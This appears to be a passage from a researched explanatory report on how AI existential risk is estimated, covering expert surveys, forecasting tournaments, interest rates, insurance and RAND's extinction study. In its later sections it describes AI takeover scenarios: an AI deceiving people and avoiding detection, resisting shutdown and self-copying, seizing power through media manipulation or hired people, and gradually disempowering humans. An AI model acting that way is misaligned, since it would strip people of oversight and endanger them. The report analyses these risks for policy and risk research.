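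For N questions, 2 × N × I approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show at least this much mismatch by chance. An expert whose results are 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62. An expert whose results are 5, 5, 5 and 5 scores about 0.0001, because half the true answers lie outside ranges that should contain 90% of them.

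An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts cannot easily raise their weight by being overconfident, because the calibration score falls much faster than the information score rises. Analysts usually exclude experts whose calibration score is below a set minimum.

None of the AI surveys in the table weights people this way. Analysts could write seed questions about test scores, chip production or cybercrime, but not about past AI catastrophes, because there have been none. They would have to assume that someone with good judgement about chip production, for example, also has it about extinction.

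In a 2020 article in *Futures*, Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the methods behind published estimates of existential risk. The methods included extrapolation, fault trees, individual opinion, structured elicitation and forecasting tournaments. They compared these on rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use for researchers with few resources, and usefulness for policy, and found no single best method. Their main criticism was that people who study existential risk often quote figures from poor applications of a method when better ones are available. For example, writers still quote a 5% chance of extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100, a figure from an informal poll at a 2008 conference in Oxford.

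By these standards, the Delphi study and the tournament are more rigorous than a one-off questionnaire, but AI Impacts has reached many more people and repeated its questions over eight years. A government can learn more from AI Impacts about what AI researchers think, but it needs the experts' written reasons to understand why people disagree.

### Who chooses to answer

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part in its survey. If worried researchers were more willing to respond, the results would overstate the profession's concern. Sandkühler and colleagues compared response rates across groups of researchers and found them mostly similar. This reduces the concern about bias from the characteristics they could observe, but nobody knows what the people who did not respond think about extinction.

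Self-selection can have a large effect. The organisers of a public event about AI risk at Harvard University asked the audience a question adapted from the 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40% and 60% before the event began, compared with 5% among the AI researchers in the survey. People who go to an evening event about extinction from AI are clearly not typical, but selection may not explain the whole gap, because the organisers changed the wording slightly, offered ranges instead of a blank space, and asked the question more than two years later.

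The tournament had a milder version of this problem. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. About half of the experts also dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. In 2026, LEAP's experts gave a lower probability of catastrophe than the tournament's AI experts had in 2022, although AI had become far more capable. The institute recruited different people for each, so these figures do not show that experts became less worried.

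Selection can also make the estimates too low. People who expect AI to kill everyone may avoid a career in building it, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent those who are optimistic about their field's potential. Many AI researchers also know little about the arguments for existential risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that those least familiar with AI safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. This could be because the arguments persuade people who study them or because only people who are already worried study them, and a survey taken at a single time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

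The most publicized estimates come from people who volunteer them. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger knows the technology well, but a journalist who collects such statements will mostly hear from people with strong views who want to share them.

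### How the question changes the answer

AI Impacts used several versions of its extinction question in 2023. The median probability was 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment from any future AI advances, but 10% when the question specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so its probability should not be higher, and the difference is hard to explain as a considered judgement. Different people answered the two versions, but chance is an unlikely explanation with hundreds of respondents for each. Naming a specific cause probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

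When AI Impacts limited the question to the next 100 years, the median was 5%, the same as with no time limit. AI Impacts' *FAQ* treats this similarity as evidence that the result is robust. This is a fair reply to critics who thought the 5% came from one badly worded question. But the similarity also suggests that many respondents chose a convenient number for "unlikely but worth worrying about", whatever the event or period.

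Questions about dates are even more sensitive to wording. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform humans at every task by 2047. Other respondents, asked when machines would be able to do every job, gave a 50% chance by 2116. A machine that outperforms people at every task can presumably do every job, so the dates should be close together.

The response format had the largest effect in a comparison the institute made with members of the public. When it asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When it then asked for odds in the form "1 in …" and gave examples, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, the median fell to 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. People who think in percentages seldom give an answer below 1%, and people who have just read about lightning may be drawn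 to very small numbers. It is unclear how much the format would affect experts and superforecasters, who have more practice with probabilities.

Earlier estimates can have a similar influence. The tournament gave participants a list of seven previous figures for AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. Sharing earlier research is reasonable, but it makes participants' forecasts less independent of those estimates.

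The reported figure also depends on the choice of average. Suppose five experts answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The median is 5% and the mean is 17.2%. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product of the five answers, is 3.6%. A journalist could quote any of these as the experts' view, although the 60% answer alone accounts for most of the mean.

Forecasters sometimes answer a different question from the one readers have in mind. For one LEAP question about the speed of progress, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of panellists would later say that the world most resembled each of several scenarios. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which some readers took to mean a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario would also have answered 23%. According to a comment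 on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it corrected its report after a critic pointed out the problem.

### Why debate barely moved the two camps

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, after four months, neither the experts nor the superforecasters in the tournament had substantially changed the other group's views. The designers had expected discussion to bring forecasts closer together. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then joined mixed teams. They could earn money for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

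They suggest that people look harder for evidence that supports their existing opinion when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Other explanations are less critical of the participants. Both sides may already have known the main arguments, so the discussion contained little new evidence. Superforecasters could also reasonably doubt an argument from specialists who chose their field because it worried them.

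The adversarial collaboration tested some of these explanations. Its participants studied each other's arguments for weeks and looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best cruxes was whether an independent testing organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the twenty-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point.

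The expected change is so small that most of the disagreement is not about the next few years. Sceptics tended to start from how rarely the world changes completely, so they wanted strong evidence for each step towards disaster. The concerned group thought a technology that could replace human intelligence had no useful precedent. Neither starting point is a forecast that can be checked in 2030.

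The groups were closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery in that time, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon a disaster might happen and how severe it would be, and less about whether AI is dangerous.

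### Forecasters' record on AI

Some of the tournament's questions now have answers, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the first 38. AI had progressed faster than most participants expected. This table gives the average probabilities participants assigned to what happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

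| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, questions from many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters did worse on all four outcomes. These outcomes depend largely on the rapid improvement of language models, so the superforecasters' errors are closer to one mistake than to four. Over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Neither group was always too cautious about technology, since both expected the cost of green hydrogen to fall much further than it had by 2024.

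The experts on LEAP seem to have made a similar mistake more recently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The institute found another case in 2025, when it asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the risk of people causing an epidemic, deliberately or by accident, that kills more than 100,000. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities. One was matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts expected this after 2030, but a model had already done it by the time the institute published the study.

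This record is a reason for people who expected slow progress to raise their risk estimates, but perhaps not by very much. LEAP's experts put the risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 2% overall and at 5% if progress to 2030 is rapid. An expert with these estimates who became certain of rapid progress would multiply the overall estimate by about 2.5, whereas the two groups in the adversarial collaboration differed by a factor of more than 160. Superforecasters also no longer expect slower progress than experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert.

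### Why accuracy may not carry over to extinction

The institute compared tournament forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions with their views on long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate forecasters had agreed about extinction, that would have been some evidence about who was right.

Part of the reason is that ordinary scoring hardly tests judgement about rare events. Many tournaments use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 1% receives a penalty of 0.0001, and a forecast of 0.01% receives almost none. A forecast of 30% for another event that does not happen receives a penalty of 0.09, as much as 900 forecasts of 1%. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate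 every rare danger a hundredfold and still have an excellent record.

Forecasters can also do well on most short-term questions by expecting little to change. In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. But a habit of expecting little change could badly mislead them about a technology without precedent. AI experts may have the opposite habit, since people in a fast-moving field can come to expect every trend to continue.

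If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to credit the forecasters who had thought it likelier. Survival until 2100 would be only weak evidence for the sceptics, because the sceptical group put the probability of survival at 99.88% and the concerned group put it at 80%. Someone who initially thought both groups equally likely to be right would then give the sceptics only about a 56% chance of being right.

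*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes a partial solution called reciprocal scoring, which the tournament used for its long-term questions. Forecasters earn rewards for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. They have a reason to think carefully now because the rewards don't have to wait until 2100. The method cannot correct an error that the whole group shares, and a forecaster with an unusual but correct view might score better by hiding it.

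Language models can produce more forecasts, but they add few independent opinions. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models answered the question from the 2023 survey. Their typical answer was about 10%, and letting them reason for longer barely changed it. Models learn from human writing, including articles about such surveys, so their agreement may largely reflect what people have already said. The institute launched a dashboard of models' forecasts in September 2026, partly because the best models now approach superforecasters' accuracy. But the models have shown this accuracy on questions with known answers, so it is still unclear whether it extends to forecasts of extinction.

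The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that these probabilities should not guide policy because, unlike almost all other quantitative forecasts, they do not come from a validated model or method. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP. Within a few years, the institute can check the panel's predictions of cybercrime losses against the FBI's figures and learn whether the experts tend to be too high or too low. For extinction, the surveys reliably show that many informed people consider the risk serious and that others consider it very small, but they give little evidence about who is right.

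### Reading expectations from interest rates

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so their behaviour might be a better guide than survey answers. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish looked for evidence of expectations about AI in long-term interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect to die soon or to become much richer. If many people expected AI to cause either extinction or an economic boom, they would save less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise.

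In a standard economic model, the interest rate after inflation is roughly:

r = ρ + p + γg

Here ρ is people's ordinary impatience, p is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people become richer. With ρ at 1%, g at 1.5%, γ at 1 and no risk of extinction, the rate is 2.5%. A 50% chance of extinction within ten years is about 6.7% a year and would raise the rate to 9.2%. Growth of 30% a year would instead raise it to 31%. Long-term rates were below 2% after inflation when the three economists published their argument, so they concluded that investors as a group did not expect such transformative AI within about 30 years.

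The main objection is that investors who expected extinction would have little way to profit from it. They could not collect winnings afterwards, and although they could borrow money to spend beforehand, banks limit how much anyone can borrow. A few well-informed investors might therefore be unable to move a market worth trillions of dollars. Chow and his colleagues reply that investors could profit earlier, by betting on higher interest rates and selling once other people became worried. The bet would lose money every year until then, so it works only if others become worried while the investor can still afford to wait.

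Interest rates are also a poor measure of moderate risks. A 10% chance of extinction over 30 years is about 0.35% a year, which would raise the rate in the same model only from 2.5% to 2.85%. Government borrowing, inflation and an ageing population can all change interest rates by more than that. Low rates in 2023 were therefore evidence against a widespread expectation of imminent extinction or explosive growth, but were compatible with most of the estimates in the surveys.

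## How is severity estimated, and could an AI catastrophe kill everyone?

The forecasters in the surveys estimated the probability of a predefined event, such as the death of 10% of humanity. Risk analysts also have to estimate how bad an event would be. They can measure severity in several ways, and the choice of measure matters most for the worst outcomes, because money measures the harm from a blackout fairly well but is a poor measure of the end of humanity.

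### Deaths, money, time and recovery

After a disaster, officials count the people it killed directly. Statisticians later estimate excess deaths, the deaths beyond the number expected in a normal period. In a long blackout, these would include the deaths of people whose dialysis clinic had closed or whose homes became too cold.

Economic loss is the cost of repairs plus the output lost in the meantime. Suppose a region produces $10 billion of goods and services a week. An attack that halves production for two weeks costs $10 billion in lost output, and so does a fault that cuts production by 5% for twenty weeks. The attack would probably kill more people, because hospitals and water companies keep only limited fuel for their generators. Analysts therefore need to know how deep the disruption is and how long it lasts, as well as what it costs.

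Recovery can matter more than the initial damage. If a disaster cuts a country's output by 20% and output returns steadily to normal over five years, the country loses half a year's output (20% × 5 / 2). If output stays 20% below normal, the country loses that much every two and a half years. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) includes whether "recovery capacity" is preserved among the factors that determine how severe an AI catastrophe would be. In the outage example, the stock of spare equipment is part of that capacity.

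Analysts sometimes convert deaths into money so that they can add them to financial losses. US agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of a safety rule. At that rate, the deaths of everyone alive would come to more than $80 quadrillion, or hundreds of times the world's annual output. But the agencies' figure is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves, so it can't sensibly be applied to human extinction, which would leave nobody to pay.

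### An exceedance curve

An exceedance curve shows the chance per year that losses exceed each level. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published figures detailed enough to build one (Lloyd's, 2023). With the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, it modelled a cyberattack on a major financial payments system at three levels of severity and estimated how much economic output the world would lose over the following five years. The scenario does not depend on AI, but AI might make such an attack easier.

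| Severity | Loss | Chance in a year | Chance of a loss at least this large | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | $2.2 trillion | 3.32% | 3.94% | $73 billion |
| Severe | About $9.5 trillion | 0.50% | 0.62% | $48 billion |
| Extreme | $16 trillion | 0.12% | 0.12% | $19 billion |

The fourth column is the exceedance curve. Assuming at most one such attack a year, each figure is the chance of that level plus the chances of all worse levels. The chance of losing at least $9.5 trillion is therefore 0.50% + 0.12% = 0.62%. The last column multiplies each loss by its probability, and the three results add up to $140 billion, the expected loss that Lloyd's published. The release gives no loss for the middle level, but the other figures imply about $9.5 trillion.

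The release describes its probabilities as covering the next five years, but it also calls the one with a 3.32% probability a "1 in 30-year" event, which makes 3.32% a yearly chance. The table uses the yearly interpretation. A yearly chance of 3.32% is about 15.5% over five years, so a reader who chose the wrong interpretation would misjudge the risk by a factor of almost five.

The average loss in this model is $140 billion a year, but 96% of years have no loss from such attacks and the rest lose at least $2.2 trillion each. The average is also a weak guide to the risk of the worst case. If the chance of the extreme attack, which causes a $16 trillion loss, doubled to 0.24%, the average would rise by only 14%.

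AI could change the curve by making attacks more frequent or more damaging. If it made every attack twice as likely, all the probabilities would double, and so would the average loss. If it helped attackers delay repairs without making attacks more frequent, each loss would be larger but just as likely. An analyst who tracks only the number of attacks would miss the second change.

Even a $16 trillion loss is only about 3% of world output over five years. That would be a very serious recession, far above California's $1 billion threshold, but most people's daily lives would continue. The model also measures severity by gross domestic product, so it does not count deaths.

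### How insurers add up losses that arrive together

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. It can expect about 100 claims a year, and its annual bill will nearly always be between $70 million and $130 million. Now suppose all the companies rely on the same AI model, which has a 1% chance of failing each year, and that they all claim if it fails and none claim otherwise. The average annual bill is still $100 million, but each year the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion.

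According to *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. He is concerned about a fault in a widely used model that causes thousands of claims at once.

Insurers estimate such losses with accumulation scenarios, in which they imagine a specific event, identify the customers it would affect, check which policies would pay, and add up the claims. For example, an insurer might assume that a faulty update to an AI model harms 30% of the 2,000 customers that use it. If those 600 companies each claim $3 million for business interruption, the insurer pays $1.8 billion. If shareholders then sue the directors of 200 of the companies and each case costs the insurer $5 million, the total rises to $2.8 billion. The insurer can compare this total with its capital even if it doesn't know how likely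 the faulty update is.

The example involves two types of policy, and an insurer that examined each separately could underestimate the total loss. CyberCube's *AI Catastrophe Risk* therefore treats AI as a risk that affects many lines of insurance, and groups possible events into six families to help insurers find where the losses would fall. CyberCube sells risk models to insurers, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

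The largest published figure for AI comes from a scenario that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that AIUC thinks an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage and trillions in wider losses. The wider losses depend on how people react, because they would come from insurers withdrawing cover, businesses using less AI and investors leaving the industry. Some people in the insurance industry think the warning is exaggerated and part of an effort to sell new AI policies.

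Actual claims are much smaller. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) summarises a study of AI losses that Allianz Commercial published in November 2026. Allianz is tracking claims worth millions of euros, including accidents allegedly caused by faulty AI safety systems in vehicles, and expects such cases to cost the industry around $100 million, a thousandth of the direct damage in AIUC's scenario. AI would not yet rank among the 20 largest causes of commercial insurance losses, although it rose from tenth to second in Allianz's 2026 survey of what businesses worry about.

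Allianz suggests that the records are incomplete, because insurers may file an AI loss under cybercrime or product liability, and investigators may not notice that AI was involved. Allianz also describes "AI-dependency" losses, in which something other than AI causes the initial failure, but the company has relied on AI for so long that it cannot easily work without the technology. A warehouse fire, for example, is not an AI incident, but it will cost more if the staff no longer know how to plan deliveries themselves.

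### What AI exclusions show about the risk

Many existing insurance policies neither include nor exclude AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and it may require them to pay for losses they never priced. AIUC estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is silent. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) adds that the exposure is concentrated on a few model developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

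Insurers have begun to specify whether their policies cover AI, more often excluding it than covering it, according to the law firm Fenwick. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Another, CG 40 48, removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. Verisk defines generative AI as any system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text, images and code, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

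AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have also asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims. WR Berkley's proposed wording applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG told regulators that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions but wanted the option of using them later. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that Verisk's Joe Lam did not know how many insurers had adopted its forms by July, though a lawyer who handles insurance disputes expected rapid adoption.

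These exclusions are weak evidence that insurers expect a catastrophe. Much of the pressure to exclude AI risks comes from ordinary lawsuits. A solar company, for instance, is seeking at least $110 million from Google over allegedly false statements in an AI-generated search summary. Insurers also exclude some events because they cannot price them. Suppose an insurer considers selling $100 million of cover against the failure of a popular model, and its experts put the yearly chance anywhere from 0.1% to 5%. The expected yearly claim is between $100,000 and $5 million. A price near the bottom of that range could ruin the insurer, and few customers would pay one near the top. It is therefore sensible for the insurer to refuse the business even if the true chance is 0.1%.

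Some insurers sell cover instead. Lloyd's introduced a policy for losses from AI errors in 2025, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer AI cover worth billions by 2030 if the whole industry cooperated. The broker Marsh opposes sweeping exclusions, and its chief executive, John Doyle, warns of "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

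Insurance prices would be weak evidence of extinction risk even if every insurer sold AI cover. A policy usually lasts a year and has a maximum payout, so a disaster that destroys a company costs its insurer the same as one that destroys the whole economy. Nobody would make a claim after extinction, so an insurer that believed in a 10% chance of it and one that thought it impossible could reasonably charge the same premium.

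### RAND's test of whether AI could cause extinction

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, explains their approach in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They assumed that an AI wanted to kill everyone and asked only whether it could. The report therefore covers feasibility and gives no probability that an AI would try.

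| Means | RAND's finding | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | People are too numerous and too widely spread |
| Pathogens | Could not tell whether extinction was likely, and could not rule it out | Isolated communities would survive the first outbreaks |
| Geoengineering, here the deliberate heating of the planet | A true extinction threat, but AI's role in it is unclear | The work would be very large and hard to hide |

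The standard for extinction is much higher than for any catastrophe in the severity table at the start. Vermeer calculates that a disease killing 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, while a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover eventually. RAND would not count such a disease as an extinction threat by itself, although it would be by far the worst disaster in history.

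The geoengineering finding is a possible counterexample to the team's hypothesis. Vermeer says that causing human extinction would be very hard for an AI but not impossible. Even if the team had found none of the three candidate methods convincing, this would not have proved its hypothesis, because another method might work.

RAND also considered what would happen if an AI combined these means or left some survivors. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's warning that a small population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. Whether a collapse led to extinction could therefore depend on how quickly the survivors recovered. If they faced a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, their chance of dying out within 1,000 years would be 63%, but it would be about 10% if they recovered within a century and the danger then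 ended.

According to RAND, an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of doing so;
- control over the physical systems involved;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection;
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers.

The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing, which also makes them useful as indicators. Researchers can test models for deception, and governments can track how much infrastructure AI controls and how many power stations and chip factories still need human staff. Progress on one can bring progress on another, since a deceptive AI might persuade people to give it access to more machines. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

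Some sceptics think AI could not kill everyone because it would need people to maintain it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments about AI risk, includes the view that an AI that depended on human infrastructure would stop working when civilisation collapsed, leaving some people alive. RAND makes a similar point about present systems, whose power and data centres would almost certainly shut down if enough people died. The argument is strong if an AI attacks soon, but weaker if it waits until robots can do the maintenance.

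RAND's claim that extinction would have to be intentional is more open to dispute. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that catastrophe does not require hostility or an explicit intention to harm humanity. People have driven many species to extinction by clearing land for farms, without intending to. RAND's claim is reasonable for the three means of extinction its report examines, which would take a sustained effort, but it does not cover an AI that gradually took over farmland, water and energy for its own purposes.

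### What changes if the AI is already in control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It mainly argues that an AI would take control first and would then need no single decisive weapon, because it could use any means over any period. For example, the AI could order some people to attack others, or it could restrict food supplies over many decades. The organisation also asks why an AI much more intelligent than people should limit itself to three methods that RAND's researchers had thought of.

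The reply uses the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 to argue that a takeover might require relatively few deaths. The bombing killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, which had some 9 million inhabitants, surrendered. At the same ratio, about a million deaths would be enough to make the whole world surrender. The example is weaker than it looks because a German army had already invaded the country and was threatening to bomb other cities, and the Dutch government could surrender for everyone. An AI would first need some equivalent of that army, and no single government could surrender for the world.

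The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI might acquire such power by manipulating the media, or by stealing money and hiring people. It admits that this is speculative and that calculation could do little to prove or disprove it. One commenter on the reply objected that RAND had deliberately chosen a narrower question and that the critics had changed it. Another wanted a concrete example of how an AI would kill everyone.

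RAND and the Existential Risk Observatory can both be right, because they address different questions. RAND asks whether a particular means could kill everyone while people could still resist, hide and repair the damage, and the Existential Risk Observatory asks what could happen once they no longer could. How much RAND's findings affect the total risk depends on how likely a takeover is. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that AI takes permanent control, a 30% chance that it then causes extinction, and a 0.1% chance of extinction by a direct attack without an earlier takeover. The total is about 3.1%, and proving a direct attack impossible would reduce it only to 3%. If the chance of a takeover is instead 0.1%, the total is about 0.13%, and the same proof would remove about three-quarters of it.

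The argument about unlimited time also depends on the AI's aims and on how secure its control is. An AI that nobody can remove has plenty of time to kill people, but it may have no reason to, since they no longer threaten it. If its control were less secure, people might regain control before extinction, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is much more pessimistic and argues that the present course of AI development has an unacceptably high likelihood of ending in human extinction.

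RAND's narrow scope does lead to some practical recommendations. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting chemicals that heat the planet and improving pandemic surveillance, all of which would also protect people from threats unrelated to AI. He rejects shutting down AI development because people value its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. This judgement about benefits and risks does not follow from the analysis of the three means. The Existential Risk Observatory thinks a wait-and-see approach would be irresponsible, but it approves of RAND's focus on AI's capabilities rather than its goals, since a person could also direct a sufficiently capable system to cause harm.

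### Collapse and permanent loss of control

RAND distinguishes extinction from other disasters. Its assessment of six hazards for US emergency managers (RAND, 2024) treats global catastrophic and existential risks as separate categories. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), also from RAND, covers incidents that might kill nobody or might be the start of a takeover.

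Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. The table adds a collapse from which people recover. Its death tolls are illustrative except in the first row.

| Outcome | Deaths | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | More than 8 billion | Nothing |
| Irreversible collapse | 7 billion | Survive, but never rebuild a complex society |
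| Collapse with recovery | 7 billion | Rebuild over generations |
| Permanent disempowerment | None | Live, perhaps comfortably, without control over major decisions |

A count of deaths, like the forecasting tournament's definition of catastrophe, misses permanent disempowerment. It also cannot distinguish between the two collapses. Multiplying the count by probability makes the problem worse. A 1% chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people has an expected toll of one million deaths. A 10% chance of permanent disempowerment without deaths has an expected toll of zero, so a government that used only this measure would spend nothing to prevent it.

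Death counts can also understate how much worse extinction is than near-extinction. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction also prevents all future generations. People who give little weight to those who might never be born can reject this and hold that a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would be almost as bad as one that killed everyone.

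Assessors can measure loss of control by how easily people could reverse it. They can find out whether operators can switch a system off, how long hospitals and power grids would take to return to human operation, and whether the people who knew how to run them still work there. Suppose an AI runs a country's power grid, and engineers could take over within a day. Ten years later, most of those engineers have retired, and training replacements would take two years. Nobody has died and the electricity supply may be more reliable, but people would find it much harder to take back control. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could consist of many such changes.

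## What can be said when the evidence is too thin for a probability?

RAND's extinction study examined what an AI could do to cause human extinction but gave no probability that one would try. Officials may still have to decide how much to spend on prevention without that probability. When the evidence is too thin for a trustworthy probability, analysts can report separately how much of it suggests a catastrophe, how much suggests otherwise, and how much is missing. They can also compare policies without first agreeing on how likely each future is.

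### A die with three hidden faces

Lohn (2026) explains separate reporting with a six-sided die in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. One face of the die has a star, two are blank, and nobody has seen the other three.

| Question about the next roll | Answer | How the hidden faces count |
|---|---|---|
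| How far does the evidence support a star? (Belief) | 1/6 | None has a star |
| How likely is a star? (probability) | 1/3 | They resemble the faces already seen |
| How far does the evidence leave room for a star? (Plausibility) | 4/6 | All have stars |

Only the probability requires a guess about the hidden faces. One of the three visible faces has a star, so an observer might give each hidden face a one-third chance of having one too. The die would then have two stars on average, which makes the chance of rolling a star 2/6. Belief is the chance if none of the hidden faces has a star (1/6), and Plausibility is the chance if all three do (4/6). The gap between them, 3/6, measures the observer's ignorance and would disappear if someone turned the die over.

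The three numbers are useful for different decisions. An official who must justify an expensive measure with existing evidence would look at Belief. Someone who could not survive a bad outcome would look at Plausibility. Comparing the danger with floods or pandemics requires a probability. A wide gap between Belief and Plausibility is a reason to pay for more research.

Lohn thinks that probability often works well for cyberattacks but that ignorance matters far more than chance for existential risk from AI. He cites a study in which AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. The 95% figure is a measured frequency, but it does not show how closely leaders would follow such advice in a real crisis.

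The die is also easier to assess than AI because its six possible outcomes are known. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, reserve "ignorance" for cases in which people do not know the possible outcomes or how they would come about. In such cases, analysts cannot give even a meaningful range. By this standard, people who express their ignorance about AI as a probability of exactly 50% are claiming more knowledge than they have.

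### Confidence triplets

Lohn proposes that experts state three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N), and ignorance (I). For the die, with a star as the catastrophe, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The other measures follow from it:

- Belief = C
- Plausibility = C + I, or 1 − N
- Probability = C / (C + N)

Very different triplets can give the same probability.

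| Triplet | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 25% | 99.7% |

An expert who gives the upper triplet claims to know everything relevant, so further research should not change the estimate. The lower triplet means that the expert has almost no evidence, and a single good study could move the estimate almost anywhere. Both experts would report 25%, so a minister who hears only that figure cannot tell how much evidence supports it.

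Some of the disagreement between sceptical and concerned forecasters could be only about the evidence against catastrophe. Lohn shows that a sceptic with the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and a concerned expert with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] have the same Belief in catastrophe, although their probabilities are 0.1% and 25%. This shows only that such a disagreement is mathematically possible. Nobody asked the forecasters for triplets, and their written reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence in favour.

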